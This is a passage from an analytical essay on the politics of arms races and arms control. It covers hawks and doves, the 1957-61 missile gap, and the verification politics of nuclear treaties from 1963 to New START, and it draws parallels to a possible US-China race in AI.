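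Voters do not always reward confrontation. Gottfried and Trager (2016), in *A Preference for War*, gave a large national sample of American adults a story about a dispute with Russia over resource-rich territory in the Arctic. They varied how aggressively the Russian leader spoke, whether the dispute ended in a settlement or a war, and how much of the territory each side received. Under some conditions, the president was most popular after an even split, more so than after negotiating a larger share for the United States.

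Below half, approval didn't rise steadily with the amount of territory the president got. Many participants saw a much bigger difference between 30% and 50% than between nothing and 30%. This can make a gamble attractive to a president who wants to be popular. Suppose approval would be 30% if he got no territory, 35% if he got 30% of it and 60% if he got half. He can accept 30% of the territory for certain, or confront Russia with a 60% chance of getting half and a 40% chance of getting nothing. Both options yield 30% of the territory on average, but confrontation has an expected approval of 48% (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 30), compared with 35% for the settlement. These figures are invented, but they follow the pattern in the experiment.

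An AI agreement that plainly imposed equal limits might therefore be easier to defend than one that seemed to favour China, even if the unequal agreement was better than racing. But people could disagree about what counts as equal. An equal cap on computing power, for example, could favour whichever country uses its chips more efficiently, and critics would have reason to point this out.

Aggressive rhetoric from the Russian leader also raised a president's approval after a successful war by 18 percentage points, and it made compromises that gave the United States less than half of the territory less popular. A Chinese leader who talks tough to impress a domestic audience could therefore make it politically harder for an American president to compromise. The experiment again can't show how voters judge needless confrontation, because it didn't tell participants whether Russia would have accepted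 a fair settlement without a war.

Research on audience costs, the penalty a leader faces for making a public threat and then backing down, deals with escalation more directly. These costs could keep a race going after its original justification has gone. A president who has promised to beat China in AI may find it embarrassing to slow down, even if new intelligence suggests that China would accept limits. But because audience costs are penalties for stopping, they don't show how voters would judge a president who kept going and turned out to be wrong. A president whose threat works may benefit. Gottfried and Trager cite an earlier experiment by Trager and Lynn Vavreck in which presidents had high approval after winning concessions from a foreign state.

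A direct test would need at least three groups of voters. One would read that a president accepted limits on AI, that China broke them, and that the United States suffered a specified amount of damage. Another would read that the president raced, that the race did the same amount of damage, and that Chinese documents later proved China would have kept an agreement. A third would read the second story without the documents. If the first group punished the president more than the second did, voters would be treating equal harms unequally. Comparing the second and third groups would show how much a leader gains when the error stays hidden.

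### Leaders who lost office

Disapproval in a survey matters to a leader only if it threatens something the leader cares about, such as staying in power. Colaresi used event history analysis to find evidence that leaders do lose office over unreciprocated cooperation. The method estimates a sitting leader's chance of losing office in the next period and how that chance changes with the leader's circumstances, taking into account how long the leader has already been in power.

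Small differences in a leader's annual risk of losing office add up. A leader with a 10% risk each year has about a 66% chance of lasting four years. If an unreciprocated concession raised the annual risk to 15%, that chance would fall to about 52%. These numbers are only an illustration of why a leader might worry about a modest annual penalty.

Colaresi concluded that leaders have a domestic incentive to keep rivalries going. He says this incentive depends on international conditions, so it need not apply to concessions to friendly countries. An unreciprocated concession may look careless if made to an ally but dangerous if made to a rival.

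The leaders in such data also chose when to take risks, which makes the true penalty hard to estimate. If doves mostly offer cooperation when they are well ahead in the polls, as the work by James Kim that Goldfien cites suggests, the historical record will understate how dangerous the same offer would be for a leader without that lead. The record could also overstate the danger, because a leader already in trouble may gamble on a diplomatic breakthrough, and the failed offer may then seem to have caused a defeat that was coming anyway. Survey experiments avoid these problems by randomly assigning which president makes the concession, though no real president's office is at stake.

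Evidence from past wars suggests that leaders face a lighter political penalty for confrontation. Gottfried and Trager describe a 2004 study by Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans, who found that leaders were no more likely to lose office after a war than after a crisis. A leader who turns a crisis into a war may therefore do great harm to the country without much increasing the risk of losing office. This finding has the same weakness as the evidence on concessions, because leaders may choose to fight the wars they expect to survive politically. The comparison also does not separate needless wars from those that an aggressive rival made unavoidable.

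The link between staying in office and starting crises may also depend on the leader. *The Relationships between Political Survival and Crisis Initiation* criticises theories that expect all leaders who want to stay in power to behave alike in the same circumstances, and argues that the link differs for hawks and doves. An estimate of how much confrontation hurts leaders politically on average could therefore hide a difference between the two.

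Disapproval from foreign policy professionals can matter as well as disapproval from voters. Cerny and Truex (2024), in *Under Pressure*, interviewed more than 50 American foreign policy professionals and surveyed nearly 500 about China. They found a noticeable range of opinion and no rigid consensus, but many participants thought there was some "groupthink" or "hawkflation", and roughly a quarter of those surveyed reported professional pressure. An adviser worried about his next job may argue for restraint less forcefully than he believes in it, and the president may never find out. This would make policy more hawkish even if voters were perfectly fair, although the survey figure does not show how often pressure changed anyone's advice.

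### How a concession looks from abroad

A hawk may find it easier to win support at home for an agreement but harder to convince the rival's public that the offer is sincere. Goldfien cites evidence on this from two 2021 surveys of about 4,600 Americans in total. In the surveys, the Russian leader made the gesture by closing military bases in the Arctic, and participants decided whether the United States should close some of its own.

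In one survey's hypothetical scenario, Russia had seven bases to America's nine and closed one. About 30% of participants wanted the United States to reduce its bases if the Russian leader was a hawk, compared with about 46% if he was a dove. Participants were also 31 percentage points more likely to believe that the dove wanted peace than that the hawk did. A hawk's concession convinces his own voters because it goes against his inclinations, but for the same reason it made foreigners suspect a trick.

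The other survey reversed the numbers, so that Russia started with nine bases to America's seven. When Russia closed only one, it remained ahead, and support for closing American bases was below 20% whatever the Russian leader's reputation. Participants still thought the dove more sincere, but this did little to persuade them to weaken their own side further. When Russia closed seven of its nine bases, support for reciprocating rose to 44%. If Chinese citizens reacted the same way, a token American concession from a position of strength in AI would achieve little, even under a president they trusted. The finding may not carry over, because these experiments surveyed only Americans and concerned bases that each side could count.

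Foreign leaders may see a hawk differently than their citizens do, because they have to consider whether an agreement will survive American politics. Mao Zedong told Richard Nixon that he preferred rightists, because they could do what people on the left only talked about. Goldfien finds similar reasoning in Egypt, where President Anwar Sadat found Begin exasperating to negotiate with but expected that he could win the Israeli public's support. A Chinese leader could therefore doubt a hawkish president's intentions and still think him the best person to make a deal with.

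A dove's weakness at home can also help him in negotiations. Clare (2013), in *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation*, argues that a rival has reason to offer more to a dove who faces a hawkish opposition. If the dove comes home with nothing, voters may replace him with someone less willing to compromise. On this argument, China might give a dovish president better terms to keep a hawk out of the White House. Those terms would have to outweigh American voters' extra suspicion of the dove who negotiated them.

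### Leaders who face no voters

Most research on the hawk's advantage concerns elected leaders, but most major rivalries include at least one leader whom voters can't remove. Goldfien argues that hawks should have the advantage in making peace when they lead democracies, but that doves should have it in autocracies. A leader whom the public can't punish has little need to convince them that a concession is wise. His own desire for an agreement matters more, and doves want one more than hawks do.

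Goldfien tests this on the end of the Cold War and the peace between Egypt and Israel. In both cases an elected hawk reached an agreement with an unelected dove, Reagan with Mikhail Gorbachev and Begin with Sadat. Sadat went ahead even though several foreign ministers and other senior aides resigned. His security forces broke up student protests against his 1977 visit to Jerusalem. Gorbachev replaced his long-serving foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, with Eduard Shevardnadze, which American officials took as a sign that he now controlled Soviet foreign policy. An elected dove might have kept hard-liners like Gromyko in office to reassure the public.

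The two countries differed in geography, in the balance of power and in how much other officials could restrain the leader, so any one of those factors is less likely to explain both agreements. But because both cases ended in success, they show only that an autocratic dove can make peace with a democratic hawk, not how often such pairs fail or how often other pairs succeed. Goldfien proposes studying all rivalries to find out.

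China's leaders don't face competitive elections, but they do need support within the Communist Party. Goldfien recognises that senior officials can hold some autocrats to account, but argues that this doesn't recreate the hawk's advantage, because such officials are usually experienced in foreign affairs and have much the same information as the leader. They don't need to infer from the leader's reputation whether a deal is sound, so a Chinese hawk would have no special power to persuade them.

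That argument explains why a hawk would gain little in Beijing, but a dove could still be at risk there. Well-informed officials can oppose an agreement because they are hawks, or because their careers and budgets depend on the rivalry. A leader who can't lose an election may still be overthrown or killed if people within the regime turn against him. During the First World War, Germany's leaders believed that signing a peace agreement would cost them power. Islamist militants from Sadat's own army assassinated him in 1981, with the peace with Israel among their grievances, and hard-liners attempted a coup against Gorbachev in 1991.

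Evidence about American voters can't simply be applied to China in the competition over AI. Fear of blame could keep an American president who privately favours restraint from pursuing it, while Chinese policy may depend more on what the top leader wants and what senior officials will tolerate. Goldfien suggests that ending the West's rivalries with China and Russia may take a relatively hawkish Western leader, but that dovish leaders coming to power in Beijing or Moscow could be just as important.

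## The missile gap of 1957 to 1961

In the late 1950s, many American officials and politicians believed that the Soviet Union was opening a dangerous lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). This supposed lead, known as the missile gap, never existed. The public later learned that politicians had overestimated a rival, a situation that survey experiments have not yet covered. President Dwight Eisenhower resisted the alarm, while his successor, John F. Kennedy, campaigned on it.

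The missile gap is an imperfect example of needless racing, because a country with few missiles might still cheat on a treaty. But if politicians face few consequences for exaggerating a rival's strength, they have one less reason to avoid a race.

### How four missiles became hundreds

The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on the same type of rocket a few weeks later. In November, a committee chaired by H. Rowan Gaither gave Eisenhower a secret report on American defences. The study grew out of a debate about fallout shelters, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on it, but its most alarming passages concerned missiles. According to RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021), the committee warned of a "significant" Soviet ICBM force by the end of 1959, which could catch American bombers on the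 ground in a surprise attack. These conclusions soon leaked to the press.

The intelligence agencies' joint estimates were just as alarming. The table shows how their view of Soviet strength around mid-1961 changed. The first figure comes from an internal paper in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), and the rest come from *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a history written for the CIA.

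| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs or launchers around mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| Later analysis | 4 |

The agencies could monitor Soviet missile tests but knew very little about how many missiles were ready for use. U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. In spring 1960, a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range. CIA analysts calculated that a large programme might need as many as 500,000 construction workers, and they could find no trace of such a programme. The Air Force replied that the missiles were in places the planes had not photographed.

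The analysts also assumed that the Soviets would deploy the missile they kept testing, the SS-6. It was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers, partly because its fuel could not stay in the missile for long. The CIA later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 to build only a few and wait for a better design.

Beliefs about Soviet intentions made the error harder to correct. In the JFK Library's 2011 discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the journalist Fred Kaplan described an earlier scare about a "bomber gap". When CIA analysts showed that the Soviets were not building the 500 bombers others had predicted, many officials concluded that they must be building 500 missiles instead. Almost everyone in American intelligence thought the Soviet Union wanted to be able to destroy American forces in a first strike. A few dozen missiles could not do that, so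 analysts hesitated to believe the Soviets had so few.

This looks like a hawkish bias, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was also trying to deceive the Americans. He boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and a spy in the Pentagon gave Moscow access to the American estimates. Money also influenced the estimates. The Air Force, which stood to gain bombers and missiles if the Soviet threat looked large, gave the highest ones. The Army and Navy gave lower ones, but Kaplan says people discounted them because both services had their own interests.

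The United States got its first usable satellite photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960. In 1961 a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, told Western intelligence that the missile gap was a hoax. By September 1961, American intelligence agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers.

The United States had more ICBMs than the Soviet Union. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Belfield and Ruhl, 2022, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists) cites Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear adviser of the period, who said the United States had about forty and the Soviet Union had four. Ellsberg attributed the figure of four to the 1961 estimate, but the historian John Prados said in the JFK Library discussion that no American estimate ever contained it.

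### What Eisenhower paid for resisting alarm

In January 1960, Eisenhower's defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that the estimates now described what the Soviets would probably build, rather than what they could build. This was a better way to judge a threat, but opponents suspected a trick. Senator Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing by saying that the members wanted to know why the administration had changed its "yardstick". Parkinson and Potter call this the roughest hearing of the whole controversy. They also say that the dispute led directly to the U-2 flight of 1 May 1960 to look for launch sites. The Soviets shot the plane down, and the flights over their territory ended.

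Kennedy made the missile gap a theme of his presidential campaign. In October 1960 he said on television that the Soviets would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s, as the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* records. Eisenhower and his vice president, Richard Nixon, did not refute him. A common explanation, given in the National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment*, is that U-2 photographs had proved the Soviets were weak, but revealing this would have exposed American spying.

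That account makes the evidence sound stronger than it was. At the time of the election, the official estimate still projected 140 to 200 Soviet launchers by mid-1961. According to *The Missile Gap Controversy*, an early scholarly study, Eisenhower's spokesmen generally conceded that there was a missile gap but argued that it did not matter much, because American forces were too numerous and varied for a single attack to destroy. Eisenhower could not have ended the argument by publishing his intelligence, since some of it supported his critics.

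Eisenhower could not run for a third term, so any votes lost over the missile gap hurt Nixon, who narrowly lost. According to the publisher's summary of *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap* (Preble, 2004), Kennedy owed his victory largely to his ability to exploit fears of Soviet superiority. But the election was so close that many issues could have decided the outcome. There had been a recession in 1958, and Kennedy presented the missile gap as one symptom of a country that had stagnated. The result shows that a candidate could win while accusing the government of weakness, but it doesn't show that voters chose him for that reason.

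### What the alarmed paid when they were wrong

In February 1961, within three weeks of Kennedy taking office, Defence Secretary Robert McNamara told reporters that there was no missile gap, or that if there was one, it favoured the United States. He had misunderstood the rules of the briefing, and the story reached the front page of *The New York Times*. Kennedy was furious and telephoned him, then told a news conference that it was too early to judge whether there was a gap.

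Reeves, in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, calls this answer a lie, because CIA briefers and Eisenhower had already told Kennedy that there was no gap. The record of the CIA briefing is less clear. In a letter quoted in Day's *Of myths and missiles*, CIA director Allen Dulles, who briefed Kennedy in July 1960, wrote that Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race and that he referred him to the Defense Department. Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* reported after McNamara's briefing that American intelligence still estimated that the Soviets had about 50 ICBMs ready to fire. Kennedy had good reason to doubt the gap by then, but the official figures had not yet ruled it out.

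The embarrassment did Kennedy little harm that is visible in the record. Within months of taking office, he got Congress to approve two supplements that, by Preble's account, raised the defence budget by more than 15%. On a secret recording, McNamara later blamed the "myth" on emotional but patriotic people in the Pentagon, and Kennedy joked that he had helped to spread it.

People who had warned of a missile gap did face some criticism. Senator Stuart Symington, one of the loudest of them, complained in *Where the Missile Gap Went* (1962) that the press now accused people like him of hallucination or bad faith. He pointed out that Eisenhower's own defence secretaries had believed in the gap. It was hard to single anyone out for blame because so many people had been wrong.

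Experts also kept their careers. Paul Nitze had helped to write the Gaither report, and Kennedy offered him a choice of three senior posts after the election. Nitze chose deputy secretary of defence, but McNamara wanted someone else, so Nitze took a more junior job in the Pentagon. According to his biography, *America's Cold Warrior*, Nitze warned in 1946, 1950 and 1957 that the Soviets would overtake the United States, and he was wrong each time. Kennedy made his offer before satellite images had disproved the missile gap, so it is weak evidence that anyone forgave the error. Nitze's later promotion to deputy secretary under President Johnson is better evidence, although by then officials had many other grounds for judging him.

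Kennedy had also prepared a version of the "I-made-the-right-mistake" defence, saying that if the country had to err, he wanted it to "err on the side of security". The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* is similarly lenient, describing the estimates as "reasonable, although erroneous".

Racing errors often go unseen, but this one came to light quickly. The satellite photographs stayed secret, but the columnist Joseph Alsop published the gist of the new estimate four days after it appeared. That autumn, Deputy Defence Secretary Roswell Gilpatric announced in a speech that American nuclear forces were far superior to the Soviet Union's. Secrecy protected Kennedy during the campaign, when a correction could have hurt him most, but it cannot explain why he suffered so little afterwards. Voters may have been relieved, or may have thought he had made an honest mistake. He was assassinated in 1963,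 before they could judge him on it in a presidential election.

Also, no leader in this episode dismissed a Soviet threat that turned out to be real. Eisenhower drew heavy criticism for a position that proved closer to the truth, more than Kennedy drew for one that proved wrong. That fits the idea of a blame asymmetry, but a real gap might have done far more harm than an imaginary one, and critics in 1960 could not know which they faced.

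### Whether the build-up was needless

Historians disagree about whether the United States bought fewer missiles once it learned there was no gap. Prados says that the discovery led the government to cut back the Minuteman, its new ICBM. Kaplan stresses how many it bought anyway. By his account, the White House wanted 600, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted 2,000 and the Air Force's bomber and missile command wanted 10,000. McNamara settled on 1,000 and told Kennedy that this was the lowest number he could get the Chiefs to accept.

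Both descriptions can be right, because 1,000 missiles was half of what the Chiefs had asked for and two-thirds more than the White House wanted. The cut also turned out to be smaller than it seemed, because the United States later fitted 550 of the missiles with three warheads each, which by Kaplan's calculation brought the force to more than 2,000 warheads.

The historian Tim Naftali says Kennedy asked why the country needed so many missiles. McNamara replied that the Soviets might start a major programme tomorrow and be ahead in four years. This may have been an excuse for a decision the generals had forced on him, but it was also a reasonable worry. Parkinson and Potter put the number of Soviet launchers at 38 in mid-1962 and 91 in mid-1963, up from four in 1961.

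The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) thought people had drawn the wrong lesson from the missile gap. He argued that the United States expected a gap for about three years, but then underestimated Soviet deployments for far longer. He also pointed out that American spending on strategic forces fell steeply from its level of 1956 to 1961. The missile gap is therefore poor evidence that Americans always overestimate their rivals, or that one false alarm sets off endless growth in spending. His budget figures don't show that the country needed 1,000 Minutemen, since the government could buy too many of one weapon even as total spending fell.

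The effect on Soviet choices is harder to establish. Kaplan thinks the American build-up may have spurred the Soviets to match it, but acknowledges others believe the Soviets would have built the same force anyway. Naftali, who has studied Soviet records, says Khrushchev and his colleagues feared an American attack and did not seek a first-strike capability. In late 1959 Khrushchev decided to shift money from the military to consumer goods. He planned to cut conventional forces, rely on missiles that would take years to develop, and bluff in the meantime. The bluff encouraged the United States to build the forces he feared. Khrushchev grew more aggressive after Gilpatric exposed the bluff, and Naftali believes this led to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962.

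Prados and Naftali disagreed about whether Khrushchev would have accepted restraint, the question that matters most in judging whether the race was needless. Prados suggested that arms control might have succeeded in 1961 or 1962 if the Americans had been willing to try. Naftali replied that Kennedy did try. He secretly offered to halve the number of inspections he was publicly demanding for a nuclear test ban, but Khrushchev wanted a settlement over Berlin first. The United States armed itself against a Soviet lead that did not exist, but nobody has shown that it passed up an agreement the Soviets would have kept.

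### Mistaken sprints

Belfield and Ruhl call the American rush for ICBMs a "mistaken sprint", a rush to develop a military technology in the false belief that a rival is ahead or racing hard. Their other example is the atomic bomb. Many of the scientists who urged the United States to build it feared that Nazi Germany would build one first. But in June 1942 Hitler decided against an all-out effort, because his advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years and Germany needed the resources elsewhere.

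Belfield and Ruhl argue that such sprints happen when experts who fear a dangerous opponent have little reliable information about it. Cognitive and cultural biases then lead the experts to see threats that aren't there. Alarmists drown out dissenters, as they did the Army and Navy over the missile gap, and secrecy prolongs the error. Belfield and Ruhl also report that Ellsberg, Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard each came to regard their part in a sprint as the greatest mistake of their lives. Their regret was heavy, but it was a private feeling that politicians may not expect to have and that voters do not impose.

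Belfield and Ruhl recommend better intelligence and a sober reading of it. They don't claim that every sprint is mistaken, or that every mistaken sprint is dangerous or a poor choice. They think it was right to pursue the bomb given what the scientists knew in 1942, so a sprint can be a sensible gamble even when it rests on a false belief.

They argue that a better assessment could have delayed the arrival of ICBMs, but they may overstate how much it would have changed in the 1950s. The Arms Control Association notes that the first American ICBM became operational in September 1959, months before the first Soviet one went on duty. The United States already had a serious programme, so accurate estimates would more likely have reduced the number of missiles than delayed them.

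Belfield and Ruhl think AI is especially prone to mistaken sprints because software is harder for outsiders to verify than traditional weapons. They cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who argues that a country could fake advances in AI fairly easily and lead its rivals to spend heavily trying to match something that may be impossible. In 2022 they thought some warnings in Washington of an "AI gap" with China were overblown, since the United States and its allies still led in semiconductors, influential research and talent.

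Khrushchev's boasts worked much as Cummings describes until satellites could photograph launch sites. Satellite photographs of data centres don't show what the models inside can do, so a false alarm about AI could take longer to correct. A real lead would also be easier to hide, and a leader who remembered only the missile gap might dismiss the warning signs.

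## Nuclear arms treaties and the use of inspection as political cover

The satellites that disproved the missile gap also made arms treaties easier to sign, because each superpower could count many of the other's weapons without entering its territory. Verification deters cheating and exposes it sooner. It also gives leaders political cover, because they can tell critics who call them naive that the agreement doesn't depend on trusting the rival.

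But inspection also makes voters more likely to learn of any cheating and blame the leader for it. In the invented figures below, expected blame is the chance of cheating times the chance of discovery times the punishment that follows.

| | Chance of cheating | Chance of discovery | Punishment | Expected blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 30% | 50% | 400 | 60 |
| Inspection deters cheating and gives cover | 15% | 90% | 200 | 27 |
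| Inspection deters cheating but gives no cover | 15% | 90% | 400 | 54 |
| Inspection does neither | 30% | 90% | 400 | 108 |

A leader who cares only about avoiding blame gains a little from inspections that halve the chance that a rival cheats, and much more if they also persuade voters that he took proper care. Inspections that expose a rival's cheating without deterring it leave him worse off than no inspections would, so he might even prefer a treaty whose breaches stay hidden.

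### The 1963 test ban

The Limited Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allowed underground tests unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders, as the National Archives' *Milestone Documents* explains. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, Kennedy had wanted to ban all tests, but experts weren't sure they could detect underground ones. Allowing those tests removed the need for the on-site inspections that worried the Kremlin. Kennedy also had domestic reasons to accept a partial ban, according to Miller's *Politics over Promise* (1984). He could not persuade the Joint Chiefs of Staff to support a complete ban, and he believed the Senate would reject a treaty they opposed.

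Critics could point out that the Soviet Union had abruptly broken a three-year pause in testing as recently as 1961. Secretary of State Dean Rusk assured senators that the government had "a high degree of confidence" in its ability to detect violations. Time also reported that he said such a treaty could not rest on faith and trust, because neither country trusted the other.

The Joint Chiefs backed the treaty on four conditions. The United States would keep testing aggressively underground, maintain modern nuclear laboratories, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests if the Soviets cheated, and improve its ability to detect secret tests. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat and an authority on nuclear policy, insisted on having the details in writing. The Senate then approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

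Only the last condition concerned verification. Readiness to resume testing would have limited the harm from Soviet cheating, but the other two conditions kept the competition going in a form the treaty allowed. Underground testing increased after 1963 and, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, continued for three more decades.

Some underground tests leaked radioactive debris, and a leak could violate the treaty if the debris crossed a border. A State Department document published by the National Security Archive describes a tacit "gentleman's agreement" between the two governments not to publicise these incidents, so each government knew of possible violations that its citizens could not judge.

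### How monitoring disputes armed the opponents of SALT II

The second Strategic Arms Limitation Talks treaty (SALT II), which President Jimmy Carter signed in June 1979, was harder to check because it limited the qualities of missiles as well as their numbers. Each side would rely on "national technical means", such as satellites and listening posts, rather than inspectors on the ground. Satellites could count missile silos, but to learn how a new missile performed, American analysts also needed telemetry, the data it radioed back during test flights.

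Early in 1979, the revolution in Iran shut down two American posts that monitored Soviet missile tests. Defence Secretary Harold Brown confirmed a leaked estimate that fully making up the loss could take up to five years, according to a newspaper report in New Zealand's Papers Past archive. *The Key SALT Issue*, a press report from the time, described how opponents of the treaty also pointed to the case of a former CIA clerk who had sold the Soviets the manual for an American spy satellite for $3,000.

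SALT II banned encrypting telemetry only where this would hide information needed to check compliance. Beecher reported in *SALT II Both Carter and Brezhnev Are Risking Much* that critics wanted a total ban, because otherwise the United States would have to prove that it needed whatever the Soviets were hiding.

The treaty also let each side make new missiles up to 5% larger in volume than existing ones. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification* objected that American estimates of existing missiles' volume were uncertain by about 10%. If analysts put an old missile's volume at 100 units, the true figure could be from 90 to 110, so the legal limit for its replacement could be anywhere from 94.5 to 115.5.

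The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States to Monitor* (October 1979) found that the United States could monitor most of SALT II's numerical limits with high or fairly high confidence and most of its qualitative limits with moderate to high confidence, but a few provisions only with low confidence. It also found that the treaty made monitoring easier overall, because without it the Soviets could conceal whatever they liked. If senators had rejected the treaty because of poor verification, the United States would therefore have known less about Soviet missiles.

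But the danger the critics described was real. Under the first SALT agreements, signed in 1972, the United States thought it had stopped the Soviets from replacing light missiles with heavy ones. The Soviets then slightly enlarged silos built for an older missile and put the much larger SS-19 in them.

For some senators, verification was never the deciding issue. Marsh (1979), in *SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate*, reported in July that more senators believed the treaty was verifiable and that the argument was moving to defence spending. Barry Goldwater, a Republican who had doubted that the treaty was verifiable, announced that it was but that he would still vote against it.

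### The INF treaty and "trust but verify"

In December 1987, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of about 300 to 3,400 miles and allowed each country's inspectors to visit the other's sites. A complete ban is easier to check than a numerical limit because finding a single banned missile proves a violation.

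Reagan made inspection central to his case. The Foreign Service Journal (2012) describes "trust but verify" as the theme of his speech at the signing. The slogan let him sound both friendly to Gorbachev and wary to Americans. In a radio address during the Senate debate, he called the inspection system the "most stringent in arms control history".

His fiercest critics were conservatives, many from his own party. The Republican senator Jesse Helms called the treaty "an engraved invitation to cheat", according to Papers Past's *Ratifications of I.N.F. pact begin*. In a memoir published by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, an official who lobbied for the treaty recalls that 20 to 25 senators had reservations. The White House told him to get the votes against it down to 10.

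Opponents proposed new conditions. Helms wanted the treaty to wait until the president certified that Soviet figures for one type of missile were accurate, but the Senate set this aside by 81 votes to 13 (Voteview, Senate Vote 572, 1988). Steve Symms wanted proof that the Soviets were complying with SALT II, which the Senate had never approved, and lost by 89 votes to 8 (Voteview, Senate Vote 570, 1988). Gordon Humphrey wanted certification that NATO had enough supplies for at least fifteen days of conventional defence. Unlike Helms's condition, which concerned whether the Soviets had declared everything they had, Humphrey's had nothing to do with detecting cheating.

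The Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5, with four Republicans and one Democrat against. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5* reported that Democrats did most to get it through before Reagan's summit in Moscow. In return, they won a provision barring presidents from changing the Senate's interpretation of a treaty without its approval. This concession did not include any new weapons, though Reagan doubted that parts of the resolution were constitutional.

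Factors other than inspection also contributed to the margin. Reagan was a known hawk, and some doubters thought that rejecting a signed treaty would do more harm than approving it. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a prominent conservative and Reagan's former ambassador to the United Nations, took that view.

### What a dove has to pay

A less hawkish president might have needed to offer more. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, argue that doves can win the two-thirds Senate majority needed to ratify arms treaties, but must make larger concessions at home than hawks. They call these extra concessions the ratification premium.

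In their model, the president and a senator who specialises in defence know whether the rival would keep the treaty. The senator whose vote decides the outcome does not. Each politician judges a level of military spending by the formula

U = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + r).

Here m is the share of the country's resources that goes to the military, and r is the same share for the rival. The first part of the formula is what remains for everything else. The second is what the country gains from its share of the two sides' combined military effort, and g is how much the politician values that gain, which is higher for hawks.

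Suppose both countries spend 10% and a treaty would cut each to 5%, but a rival who cheated would stay at 10%. With invented values of 0.225 for a dove's g and 0.4 for a hawk's, the formula gives these results.

| | No treaty | Rival keeps the treaty | Rival breaks the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dove** | 1.013 | 1.063 | 1.025 |
| **Hawk** | 1.100 | 1.150 | 1.083 |

A hawkish president and a dovish one both want a treaty that the rival will keep. If the rival will cheat, the hawk prefers no treaty, but the dove still prefers to sign because he wanted to cut spending anyway. A senator who can't judge the rival therefore has the same good reason as voters to trust a treaty more when the hawk signs it, so the hawk's advantage is not by itself evidence of bias or unequal blame.

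A dovish president can reassure the Senate by winning the specialist's endorsement. Specialists tend to be more hawkish than their colleagues, so they can ask for concessions in return. Other senators can learn from the endorsement even if they know about the concessions, because the specialist would demand more to support a treaty that the rival was going to break. The concessions are usually military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover, since an unrelated favour wouldn't show that the country was safe.

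Kreps and colleagues compare two pairs of treaties, each matching a Republican president's treaty with a Democratic president's. The second pair is the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) and New START, which both limited American and Russian nuclear warheads.

| Treaty | President | Main concessions at home | Senate result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon | New submarines and bombers, which he wanted anyway | 88–2 |
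| SALT II, 1979 | Carter | Growth in defence spending raised from 3% to about 4% a year | Withdrawn |
| SORT, 2002 | George W. Bush | Little beyond reassurance | No votes against |
| New START, 2010 | Obama | About $85 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear forces | 71–26 |

Carter needed the support of Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator with a strong reputation on defence. Nunn asked for defence spending to grow by 4 to 5% a year after inflation. After five years, the budget would have been roughly 5 to 10% larger than under Carter's 3% growth. Carter resisted at first, then announced an increase of about 4% on 12 December 1979. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month, and Carter gave up on ratification.

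The political scientist Dan Caldwell, whom Kreps and colleagues cite, believes that the Senate would have approved SALT II in mid to late August. That is hard to confirm. In a count reported in Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact*, 50 senators supported the treaty or leaned toward it and 20 were undecided. To reach 67 votes, Carter would have had to keep all 50 and win over 17 of the 20 undecided senators.

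Barack Obama offered $80 billion for nuclear modernisation when he sent New START to the Senate in May 2010. After Republicans gained seats that November, he added another $4.1 billion. Jon Kyl, the Republican he had mainly been courting, withdrew his support anyway, so Obama kept the package and turned to another Republican, Bob Corker. Obama agreed that the arsenal needed some modernisation, so only part of the $85 billion was a concession to Republicans, but he said the sum was more than he would have preferred.

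Comparing SORT and New START also suggests that inspection matters less for political cover than a president's reputation does. SORT relied on inspection rules from an older treaty, and Senator John Kerry complained of a "gaping hole" in its verification, yet no senator voted against it. New START drew 26 votes against, and its new inspection system gave senators more to question. But by 2010 relations with Russia had worsened, partly because of its 2008 invasion of Georgia, and the American parties were more polarised. With only four treaties, Kreps and colleagues can't separate these influences. Across all the major Soviet and Russian arms treaties since 1945, Republican presidents generally won larger majorities, but ratification rates did not differ significantly by party.

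The premium also differs from the hawk's advantage that Mattes and Weeks found among voters, because it arises in bargaining with senators. In a poll just before the vote on New START, 83% of Americans said they had heard little or nothing about it. Voters who notice a treaty but not the spending used to secure its ratification may still see a president as a dove even as he expands other parts of the military. If AI limits followed the same pattern, a dovish president might have to promise more spending on military systems outside the agreement, which would offset some of the restraint.

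### Safeguard, price or pretext

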